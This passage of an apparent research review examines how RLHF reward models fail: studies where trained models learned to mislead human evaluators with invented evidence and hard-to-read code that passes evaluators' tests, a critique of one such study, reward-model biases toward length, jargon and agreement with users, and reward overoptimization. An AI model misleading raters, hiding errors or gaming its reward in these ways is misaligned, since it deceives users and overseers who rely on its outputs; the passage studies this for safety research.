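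The proof applies to the best policy that unlimited data would select and assumes that the rater's beliefs stay fixed. In practice, those beliefs may change. A rater who learned that this assistant always hides its errors would recognize the empty log as a failure and value it at −6. Lang and colleagues note that the true and apparent values would coincide if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly.

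Developers could also try to correct for what raters can't see. In three of four simulated cases where standard training chose the wrong behavior, a version given the rater's beliefs chose the right one. But if two outcomes always produce the same log, no number of comparisons can show how much the rater would value each one.

### Testing the idea on language models

Lang and colleagues' simulated assistant could take only a few actions. A language model may rarely write misleading responses to begin with, and real raters may be harder to fool than the formula implies. Wen and colleagues tested whether the effect appears when nobody instructs the model to mislead people.

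The study's first task came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The second task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

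For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained policies against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and the arguments supporting them. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit prompts and choose between responses from two models.

For the second task, the researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward imitated human verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one human and another and only 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness.

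The policies began as open models with about seven billion parameters each and were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then PPO. People judged outputs from before and after PPO on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per problem and could write and run their own tests.

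| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance after PPO.

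Rater preference does not explain these results well. The evaluators had to say whether an answer was correct, not whether they liked it, and they earned more for being right. They also kept trying, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training and spending slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after training, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

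The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. The reading model invented evidence before and after PPO. Before PPO, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After PPO, the arguments were more consistent and the false evidence was more convincing. PPO also made programs more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, the program written after PPO passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the APPS tests.

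Any reinforcement learning might make outputs more polished, so Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their false positive rate rose much less than it had with the earlier rewards. The harm therefore came from those rewards and not from PPO itself.

The control is harder to interpret for the reading task than for programming. A reward for correct answers does not train the model to improve its arguments, and evaluators often found those arguments unconvincing and answered "unsure". Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a failure to approve, which lowers the false positive rate even if the evaluator found no error. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, which is stronger evidence that they could judge the programs. The control used only 160 of the 250 questions.

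### What the models could not see

The control can't show why the original rewards favored persuasion. Wen and colleagues believed the rewards had copied human weaknesses, which may be true. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found a simpler possible explanation, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their critique appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier.

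In the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could not check whether a quotation was real. The policy received only the beginning of the story, because the code cut its input to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified about 86 to 88% of them as insufficient.

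When they reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The supplied starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that ignores the question and then argues for its answer is misleading, but it may have had little chance to do better.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to make it check evidence more carefully. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

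To find out how much of this improvement came from the full story, they put the truncation back but kept the other changes:

| Setup | Story | Accuracy after training | Score up while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, rerun | Truncated for the policy, absent for the reward model | Near chance | Yes |
| Repaired setup | Complete for both | 72% | No |
| Repaired setup with the original restrictions | Truncated for the policy, absent for the reward model | Near chance | No |

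In the last row, the restrictions alone did not bring back reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define here as a rising score with falling accuracy. This doesn't fit their statement that the hacking in the original experiment was "entirely due" to the missing information. Access to the story clearly made a large difference to accuracy, but something about the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered, and the researchers did not test the two separately.

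Their definition also leaves out the case where the score rises while accuracy stays near chance. In that case, the policy may be learning to sound convincing without learning to be right, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported. Testing this would require human evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

For the same reason, higher accuracy doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers became easier to catch. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original study, wrong answers that raters accept would fall from about 24% to 20% of all answers. Training would have made the model more useful overall even though its errors became harder to catch.

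Chandna and colleagues also didn't test the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming models. They did find milder problems with the programming setup, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But when they first posted their findings, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence.

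Chandna and colleagues had first posted the critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, together with a reply from the original researchers. The researchers defended the limited information as part of the design, because a reward model without the article was meant to stand in for people with too little time to check a long one. They also pointed out that they had never rewarded deception of humans or trained the model on examples of it, and that truncation is common in popular training software. They described the work as a "model organism" study, which deliberately creates a fault in a model to study it.

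This defense works better for the reward model than for the policy. A hurried rater may judge an argument without reading the whole story, though even a hurried rater can sometimes look up a quotation, as the evaluators in the human study could. But hiding most of the story from the policy makes the task harder for the model being trained, which doesn't simulate a weak rater. The paper had also presented its pipeline as standard practice and contrasted it with research that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", so few readers would have taken it for a study of deliberately flawed rewards. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without a passage, but the paper never discusses the possible effects of this omission.

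### Missing information as a separate cause

A simple formula shows how missing information can produce persuasion even with a good reward. Let the reward for an answer be

$$r = 10c + v$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $v$ measures how convincing the argument is, from 0 to 1. This reward values being right ten times as much as sounding right, and it always recognizes a wrong answer. If the policy can read the story, learning to choose correctly can raise its average reward from the first term from 5 to 10, while better arguments can add at most 1 point. If the policy can't read the story and the options give nothing away, it will be right half the time whatever it does. The first term stays at 5, and the only way to earn more is to write more convincing arguments.

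If someone then tested the policy on hurried people, the false positive rate would rise, but this would not show that the policy had learned to exploit a human weakness during training. The evaluators' errors would explain why the arguments fooled them, not why the policy learned to write such arguments. The rater behind this reward never made a mistake about correctness, and giving the policy the story would redirect most of its learning toward finding the right answer.

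If the reward model can't see the story, it can't reliably detect correctness, so the first term largely disappears even if the policy has read the whole story. The failure is the reward model's if the raters it imitates had the story, but if they also lacked it, the reward model may be accurately copying rater errors.

This also limits what the correctness control can establish. Rewarding correctness alone removes $v$ from the formula, so the policy loses its reason to write persuasive arguments whether or not it can see the story. The false positive rate should therefore rise less under either explanation. However, Wen and colleagues report that correctness improved in the control, which counts against the strongest form of the critique if that run used the same shortened stories. In that case, the policy learned something about which answers were right, perhaps from the wording of the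 options, and persuasion was not its only way to increase its reward.

Researchers can check whether a task is possible by giving a capable person or model exactly what the policy received and seeing whether they can do it, then doing the same with the reward model's inputs. Chandna and colleagues ran the first check with GPT-4o. If the task is impossible with those inputs, the experiment provides little evidence about whether raters' weaknesses caused what the policy learned.

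A better experiment would train the same model with and without access to the full story, using a reward based on human judgments in one version of each condition and a reward based on correctness in the other, and have people evaluate all four resulting models. The case that training teaches models to exploit rater errors would be much stronger if wrong answers became more convincing even when the policy and the reward model could read the full story, and mainly under the reward based on human judgments. Neither the original study nor the re-examination includes this comparison.

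### Paid raters and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, and they write that this has already happened in deployed products. But they attribute it to feedback from users, and they consider feedback from annotators, the people hired to judge responses, "importantly different".

Hired raters can receive instructions, training and tools, and they usually have no personal stake in the conversations they judge. Users judge answers to their own questions, often without checking them, and the model can influence their mood and beliefs during the conversation. Evidence that user ratings encouraged a model to mislead people is therefore weak evidence that ratings from hired raters would do the same.

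Wen and colleagues trained their general reward model on data from Chatbot Arena, where users chose between responses to their own prompts. The policy trained with that reward model misled hired evaluators, who could consult a story and earn money for a correct verdict. The result therefore doesn't show how a policy would behave if hired raters had also supplied the training data.

Partial observability affects both users and hired raters. Lang and colleagues describe a ChatGPT user who gives an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages used to produce it. A hired rater who sees only the final answer has the same problem, but a developer can fix it by showing the rater those pages and allowing time to read them.

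## Comparing the reward model with the raters it imitates

The dispute over the reading experiment was partly about whether its reward model had copied human weaknesses or had lacked access to the story. Having a reward model and its raters judge the same responses can help settle such questions. The comparison measures reward-model error even when nobody knows which response is correct.

### How a reward model misreads its raters

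A reward model has to infer what raters like from a limited number of noisy choices. If raters choose the more flattering response 52% of the time, 1,000 comparisons can't reliably distinguish that slight preference from indifference, and the reward model may learn a stronger preference for flattery or even a preference against it. It must also score responses unlike any that raters compared.

Another common problem is that reward models can reward a feature that tends to accompany good answers, and length is the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and then trained policies against them with PPO.

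| Source of the preferences | Longer response chosen | Correlation between reward-model score and length | Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: people judging answers to questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange: users' upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD: automatically generated preferences | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The last column comes from sorting responses into narrow bands by length and measuring how much the average score rose within each band. On WebGPT, PPO lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens, and almost all of the increase in reward came from the added length. Simulated raters preferred the answers of a policy rewarded only for length to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward model.

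A correlation between score and length doesn't prove that a reward model rewards length itself, since longer answers often contain more information. Singhal and colleagues found stronger evidence by observing reward models during training. The models were uncertain about most comparisons, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer response higher. In the WebGPT data, raters chose the longer answer only 56% of the time, which does little to justify such confidence.

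### Judging pairs that differ in one feature

To isolate a feature such as flattery, researchers rewrite a response to be more flattering and change nothing else. The reward model scores both versions, and several raters choose between them without knowing which is which. The raters should work under the same conditions as those who produced the original preference data. Extra time or a critique would help them catch errors, and the comparison would mix rater error with reward-model error.

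The figures below are invented. The middle column is the average probability of choosing the flattering version, calculated from the reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Raters choose the flattering version | Reward model's prediction | Where the bias enters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | At neither stage |
| 70% | 70% | With the raters, whom the reward model copies |
| 50% | 70% | In the reward model |
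| 60% | 80% | At both stages |
| 70% | 50% | With the raters, but the reward model doesn't pass it on |

For the second row, researchers would next need to compare quick judgments with informed ones. In the fourth row, the raters' bias is about 0.4 points on the Bradley-Terry scale and the reward model's is about 1.4, so more of that bias comes from the reward model than from the raters.

Many studies instead count how often the reward model scores the edited version higher, which can make an accurate reward model look wrong. Suppose the edit adds flattery, and on every pair 40% of raters would choose the flattering version. A perfect reward model would score that version slightly lower every time, so the flattering version would score higher in 0% of pairs. But if three raters voted on each pair, it would get a majority in about 35% of pairs by chance. Comparing the average predicted probability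 that a rater chooses the flattering version with the share of individual votes it receives avoids this problem.

Making pairs that differ in only one feature is also hard. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with movie reviews. They tested whether starting a review with a vowel changed the reward model's score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as though the opening vowel had lowered it.

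Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. For responses that start without the feature, the estimated effect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{+-})\right]$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is response $i$ rewritten to add the feature and $y_i^{+-}$ is that new text rewritten to remove it again. Both versions have been through the rewriting model, so habits such as correcting typos affect both and cancel out. In the movie-review example, restoring the opening vowel left the score at −5.6, which gives the correct effect of zero.

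The unintended changes cancel only if they are the same in both directions and have a separate, additive effect on the score. Length may violate the first condition, because a model may add facts when told to lengthen a response and cut them when told to shorten it. Still, when Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. They concluded that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how researchers measured it.

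### Length, jargon, lists and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this double rewriting to compare human judgments with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference dataset. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict.

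People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Random variation in the votes affects these win rates, but it is unlikely to explain the gaps, because it pulls the human figure toward 50%. A reward model that accurately captured these people's preferences should normally have chosen the longer or more technical version less often than they did.

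For list formatting, by contrast, the reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. If a policy trained on these reward models writes too many lists, the raters' preference for lists is a likely reason.

People chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models scored it higher slightly less often, so on average the reward models did not add a bias toward flattery. This doesn't rule out a human preference for flattery, because the rewriting instructions specified agreement that was "not over the top" and the judges were reading replies to somebody else's opinion. People who received sycophantic advice about their own lives rated it more highly.

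Although the overall rates for flattery were similar, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. This isn't necessarily a serious error by the reward models, because the raters agreed so little with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues' measure of agreement scores a pair 100% if all three votes match and 66.7% if they split two to one, so three people flipping coins would average 75%. The raters averaged 74.1% for flattery and 71.9% for length. The majority verdict on a particular pair was therefore often close to arbitrary, and even a perfect reward model would have contradicted many of these verdicts.

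Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time. If a developer used these models instead of people to label training data, the bias toward flattery would come from the raters.

### Whose judgments to compare

The study used new raters rather than those whose choices had trained the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited most of them through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and rated the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required expertise. Skywork combines several datasets, so there was no single group of original raters to bring back.

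This makes the jargon result hard to interpret. The reward models chose the response with jargon 47.5% of the time, far more often than the new raters, who chose it in 20.9% of the edited pairs. But in a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, that response was chosen even more often, 54.4% of the time.

The original raters may have liked jargon more than the new raters did. Or they may have liked the expertise that often came with it. In that case, they too would have rejected jargon added to an otherwise identical answer, and the reward models had mistakenly learned to favor the jargon itself. The new raters also had to justify each choice in writing, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Either difference could have made the new raters less tolerant of jargon than they would be in ordinary rating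 work.

Even after double rewriting, the two versions of a response may still differ in more than length. In one example pair, the short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and uses phrases such as "muscular fortification", so it adds information and jargon as well as words. If people and the reward model disagree about such a pair, the reward model is still wrong about those people's preferences, but researchers can't confidently attribute the disagreement to length.

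### Checking against correct answers

Other tests use an answer key instead of human judgments. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a widely used ranking. Each model scored a wrong answer to a grade-school math problem against a correct answer that was either concise or much longer. An older model scored the correct answer higher more often when it was long. Several newer models did so less often when it was long, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove a preference for length.

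All five reward models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this kind of hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Their scores also correlated weakly with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in the strongest cases.

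To test whether reward models favor agreement with users, Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model answered correctly without a user's suggestion, then added a suggestion of a wrong answer. The models favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, even though they could identify the right one.

An answer key can't show whether the raters would have made the same choice as the reward model. A reward model that penalizes expressions of doubt may misrepresent its raters' preferences or reproduce them accurately, since crowdworkers also tend to overlook errors in confident prose. *RewardExplainer* (2026) therefore describes a method that treats a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model contradicts a clear human preference and edits to the feature in both directions support it as the explanation.

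Comparing reward models with each other can also help. Three of the five came from the same training pipeline but were built on different language models, and they sided with mistaken users 43%, 31% and 24% of the time. If all three learned from the same labels, the raters can't explain these differences. Some of the variation may come from the questions, because each rate covers only those that model could answer. The raters could still be responsible for much of the bias that the three models share.

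### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better response higher. But accuracy doesn't reliably predict how a policy will turn out, so high accuracy is not a good reason to look elsewhere for the cause of a failure.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction with a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick one good response out of four. They also used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, with 16 responses per prompt, on tasks such as math, coding and factual questions. Accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on these tasks.

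Benchmark scores were much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all gave similarly good results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. A reward model may therefore score other models' responses accurately and still be a poor guide for the policy it is training.

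Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a similarly weak connection when they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that their theory classed as harmless. (They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.)

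Their theory explains why two reward models with the same accuracy can have different effects. In its simplest version, training pushes the policy toward a response $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r_\phi(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes the response and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. If the policy writes a flattering response 20% of the time and the reward model scores it one point above average, the push is 0.2. A response that is five points above average but appears only 0.1% of the time gets a push of 0.005, which is forty times weaker. Accuracy counts an error about either response equally.

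Some scoring errors can help the policy learn. In one simulation, the best response deserved a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. With perfectly accurate scores, it got stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave that response −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

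An error about a rare response is harmless only for a limited amount of training. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers longer training only if the response is exponentially rarer to begin with. A sycophantic answer that the policy seldom writes at first may therefore become common after enough optimization, as in the earlier example of the flawed proof.

Other benchmarks are designed to predict policy performance better by testing more than accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. On one dataset, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated at only 0.366 with the performance of the trained policies, while a score that also checked their reasons correlated at 0.947. However, the reward models' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, which left little variation in accuracy to compare with policy performance. *Personalized RewardBench*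 (2026) tests whether reward models capture individual preferences, and reports that its scores match the results of both best-of-n sampling and PPO more closely than those of other benchmarks do.

A policy can perform better overall, for example by improving at math, while becoming more sycophantic. To test whether the reward model is responsible for the sycophancy, researchers would need to collect responses from the policy at several points during training and have people similar to the original raters judge them. If the reward model's scores for flattering responses rose but the raters' approval didn't, the reward model would be at fault. If both rose, the reward model would be reproducing what its raters rewarded.

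## Measuring reward-model overoptimization

Researchers can recognize overoptimization when a reward model's score keeps rising as training pushes harder against it, while an independent measure of quality rises and then falls. To check for this pattern, they need policies optimized to different degrees and a measure of quality that was not used to train them.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used people as that measure. They were training models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. For this test, they optimized several policies against a reward model trained on about 47,000 human comparisons, giving each policy a different KL penalty. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with ones the posts' authors had written.

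Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization continued, the raters' approval fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The policy had developed a bizarre style by the time its KL divergence from its starting point reached about 250 nats (units based on natural logarithms). One user had summarized his post by saying he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's version began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a profane demand for change. Its summaries of other posts repeated the misspelling, the profanity and a plea for help. The project's final policies diverged by only 14 to 18 nats from their starting points.

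Rater preference and rater error can't explain this decline, because the raters read the summaries and disliked them, which the reward model had failed to predict. However, the test detects only flaws that raters notice and dislike. If the policy had learned to add plausible details that raters didn't realize were invented, their approval would have risen along with the reward model's score.

### A reward model in place of people

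Tracing the whole curve with human judgments is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model was the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its scores as the true quality of responses. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

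They measured optimization by the distance

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy. The square root is useful because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With scores shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

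The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much quality the policy gains as it starts to move, and $\beta$ is how quickly further movement reduces that gain.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, quality would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines more gradually, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

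Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several rather than deriving them. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves a policy

Best-of-n sampling changes the probability that each response is used without changing the policy's weights. A short calculation gives the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the policy's original one.

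Give every response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. A single random draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Its probability density is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which the selection makes a response of rank $u$ more or less likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under the new distribution:

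$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The $-1/n$ term is the average of $\log u$ for the winning response. With $n = 16$, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. With $n = 4096$, it is 8.32 − 1.00, or about 7.3 nats, so 256 times as many samples add only 5.5 nats. Taking 60,000 samples gives only 10 nats, and no feasible number would reach the 250 nats of the overoptimized summarization policy.

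The formula is exact if no two draws can tie. Otherwise it is only an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound and similar ones for other measures of divergence. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, "yes" and "no", with equal probability. Even always choosing the better one moves the policy by only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, so the 1.8 nats that the formula gives for $n = 16$ is far too high. Long responses seldom repeat, so the formula is usually close for them.

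Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n sampling does to achieve the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same reward-model score, people judged the summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model. KL divergence also counts changes to the policy that have no effect on its reward, so it is a good measure of how much optimization a single method has applied but a poor one for comparing methods.

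### What moves the peak

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before quality fell. With reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, and only $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew. Proxy size therefore made little difference early in optimization but mattered more as optimization continued.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from 2,000 helped considerably, but training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference.

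The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started at a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend or to predict the behavior of much stronger systems.

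In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with a KL penalty had no higher gold scores at a given KL divergence than policies trained without one. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

They found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score that each could deliver by selecting from up to 8,192 responses. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the limit on KL divergence, their theory says that the gain in quality grows roughly as

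$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Either the data or the optimization limits the real improvement. Once $K$ reaches the level the data support, further optimization brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting errors. Because the data enter through a logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 nats of extra movement. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only 40%.

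For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically. The general pattern held when the simulated raters made random errors in their choices. Aouad and colleagues did not test the formula with human raters or by training a policy's weights.

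### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model's score serves as the true reward, the informed judgment and the actual verdict, so the setup rules out rater preferences and rater errors as causes. The experiments therefore show that reward-model error alone can produce the rise and fall in the gold score, but they don't measure how much of a deployed model's sycophancy comes from that error.

One prompt from Gao and colleagues illustrates both the strength and the limit of the design. It asks the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As the number of samples grew, a small proxy reward model selected these answers, among others:

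| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Going from the sponge to the tornado looks like textbook overoptimization, since the proxy score jumps and the gold score collapses. But the gold score for the pothole is higher than for the sponge, which is the right answer. By the rules of the experiment, the pothole is an improvement. The people whose choices trained the gold model might have agreed, or the gold model might have misread them, and nothing in the experiment can settle which. (Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.)

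The gold and proxy models were also both built from GPT-3, so they may share some mistakes. If both overrate the same kind of bad answer, the gold score will rise along with the proxy score, and the experiment won't reveal the problem. The summarization study could have revealed such a mistake if its raters noticed it.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen.

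Regressional Goodhart is the simple case described earlier, where errors are independent and normally distributed, and quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. It accounts for part of the gap between the proxy and gold curves from the start, so it affects $\alpha$.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held for ordinary responses fails for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the preference data, but not when they are ten pages long. Gao and colleagues favor this explanation for the eventual fall in quality, so they associate extremal Goodhart with $\beta$.

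In causal Goodhart, the reward model relies on a feature, such as length, that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the reward model. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and cautioned that their curves might not apply to models that could.

Whether a KL penalty works also depends on how likely extreme reward-model errors are. If the errors are normally distributed, large ones are too rare to have much effect, but if they are heavy-tailed, large ones are much more common and the penalty can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

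For example, suppose the chance that a response from the starting policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$, and that the highest scores are entirely due to error. Only one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. If the policy learns to write such responses 1% of the time, its average score rises by at least 100 points. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.13 nats, less than that from choosing the better of two samples. Only one response in a trillion scores above a million, but writing such responses just 0.1% of the time adds at least 1,000 points with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. The policy can therefore get more reward with less divergence by writing more extreme responses less often. Quality barely changes, because nearly all of the policy's responses are the same as before.

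The same trick fails when scores are normally distributed. Under a limit of $K$ nats, the average score can rise by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, which is about half a standard deviation for 0.13 nats.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, though they warned that future sources of reward might differ. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the declines in quality that researchers have measured so far. Heavy tails alone would also leave quality flat rather than lower it.

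*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which more severely penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. In the example, Rényi divergence of order 2 would be about 9 nats for the first policy and 14 for the second, so the more extreme policy would receive the larger penalty instead of the smaller one. The paper proves that limiting this divergence bounds the reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions.

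### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

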